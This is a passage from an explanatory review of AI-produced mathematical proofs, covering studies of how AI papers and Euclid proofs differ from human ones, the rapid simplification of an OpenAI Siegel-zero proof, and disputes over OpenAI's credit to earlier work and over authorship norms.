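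| Emphasis of the text | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Uncertainty and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining the method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The AI texts put more emphasis on settling the problem, while the human papers put more on what a later researcher would need. The direction of every difference stays the same when any one of the 11 problems is removed. These results fit Tao's concern that AI speeds up the first stage he describes and neglects the later ones.

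But the comparison is biased because the human papers were about problems that AI systems were later reported to have solved or advanced, so most of those papers presumably fell short of a full solution. An author who has proved only a special case has good reason to discuss limits and suggest further questions, whether or not AI is involved. A fairer test would compare AI and human solutions to problems of similar importance.

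Ding had complete AI papers for only five of the problems, and the main comparison relied on structured summaries, which naturally stress the result. Ding found differences in the same direction when using the complete papers. Most of the AI results came from OpenAI, so the study may partly reflect how one company presents its work. The study also measures what the texts emphasise, which is only indirect evidence of whether anybody learned from them.

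### How AI systems prove Euclid's theorems

To study the arguments themselves, Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook that builds each theorem on earlier ones. Opus went through the full set three times and the other two models once each. For each proposition, a model saw only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite. Li and colleagues then compared its citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

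In this comparison, the similarity of two proofs is the number of sources that both cite divided by the number that either cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and Euclid's. Definitions and axioms made up about 40% of Opus's citations and 13% of Euclid's.

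Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme example. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this by contradiction, using three earlier propositions. The AI proof checks the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs share no citations. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". They told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, but this made almost no difference.

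Part of the gap probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often leaves an axiom unstated. More than two-thirds of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how finely they cited the steps. This difference in citation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models also cited earlier propositions than Euclid did.

It is unclear how far this finding extends to research. The unit distance proof relies on deep published theorems, so it was not built from scratch. But Alon and colleagues found one part of it "unnecessarily subtle". The model had worked out a weaker version of an argument that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published. An expert who knew their theorem could have cited it and saved the reader some work.

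Li and colleagues suggest that this style makes AI proofs harder to follow, but they didn't test any readers. Tao describes a different risk, that AI writing can become too smooth. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out Bourgain's work. If an AI system removed every sign of difficulty, readers might enjoy the text more but learn less from it.

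### The race to simplify a proof

The work on Siegel zeros is better evidence of whether understanding can come after an AI proof. Quanta Magazine reports that a Siegel zero, one very close to 1, would have had some welcome consequences, such as implying that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to prove that Siegel zeros do not exist, and he found seeing the proof emotional.

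OpenAI released its proof on October 6. By October 19 Tao had written a sketch of the argument. Barreto and two others used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to improve on Green's version. In early November Quanta Magazine described an emerging competition for the shortest and simplest proof, which seemed to be replacing the race to be first.

Mathematicians simplified the separate proof that Siegel zeros do not exist, even though another theorem in the same release, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width, already implied this. That is good evidence that, as Thurston would have expected, they wanted to know why the result is true as well as whether it is.

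The episode also supports those willing to accept an answer before they understand it, because understanding followed within weeks, with help from AI systems. Tao thinks canonicalization is the stage AI tools can speed up least. Barreto's three-page proof is not yet a textbook chapter, but finding a better proof is part of that stage, and AI clearly helped.

Few AI proofs will get this much attention. Number theorists had struggled with Siegel zeros for generations, so many experts were ready to read the proof, and its argument was easy to shorten. The simplified Navier–Stokes proof still fills more than 110 pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, thought people might have been less willing to check it if the digested version had been longer. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, and a typical one concerns a question that only a few specialists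 can follow.

### Credit for earlier work

Readers need to know which ideas in a proof are old to judge whether it introduces a new method. Several mathematicians complained that OpenAI obscured which ideas were old when it published its ten results in August. Their complaints concern published papers, unlike the later dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases. One concerns OpenAI's new bound on how densely spheres can fill a space of very high dimension. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He calls this effectively plagiarism and thinks it was deliberate.

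The other case is the construction of a non-sofic group, a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge until he and his colleagues found that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

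OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the ten problems for at least a decade, but later changed this wording. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. In its announcement, OpenAI says that attribution should reflect how a result was produced, so claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would be misleading. That principle divides credit between OpenAI's staff and its model, but doesn't address Miller's complaint about credit for earlier authors.

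The article makes a good case that OpenAI's first announcement was wrong and that important credit was missing. Its evidence of deliberate misconduct is weaker, because it covers two of the ten results, and Fournier-Facio blames OpenAI's publicity and thinks the company's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) complains more broadly that such publicity distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

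The missing credit also affects how much of a breakthrough the results are. If the crucial argument about spheres dates from 2016, OpenAI's model still deserves credit for the improved bound, but much less for the method. The two earlier papers on groups also show that mathematicians were already making progress on the problem, so it was less stuck than the announcement suggested.

Wood had noticed the same fault in the unit distance paper and explained why it is harder to interpret when the author is a machine. If a human omits a closely related paper, colleagues usually assume that the person didn't know it. A language model may have trained on almost the whole literature, so nobody can easily tell whether it rediscovered an idea or reused one. It makes sense to hold whoever publishes the proof responsible for checking, because they can search for earlier work before claiming novelty.

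The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, takes this approach. It recommends that mathematicians actively try to find and credit the sources of a result, say openly if they cannot do this satisfactorily, and disclose their use of AI. In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. This may be true of some of them, but readers need the rule on sources to tell what is new.

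The declaration and OpenAI disagree about authorship. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans, while OpenAI wants to credit its system with the mathematical arguments. Cainelli and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing between them, by separating three contributions:

- choosing the problems, building the tools and running the search
- training the model
- digesting the solutions and explaining them to others

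They want mathematicians to give more weight to the first and third. People who digest a proof would also have to establish which of its ideas are new, and would say in their paper that an AI system made the original discovery. This would reward work on the later stages in Tao's account without hiding the machine's part in the first stage.

The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study went further and asked companies not to test internal models on advanced problems at all, if the Association for Human Mathematics describes the group's first recommendation correctly. That would prevent disputes like Miller's, but it would also have prevented or delayed the unit distance disproof and the papers that followed from it, because OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.
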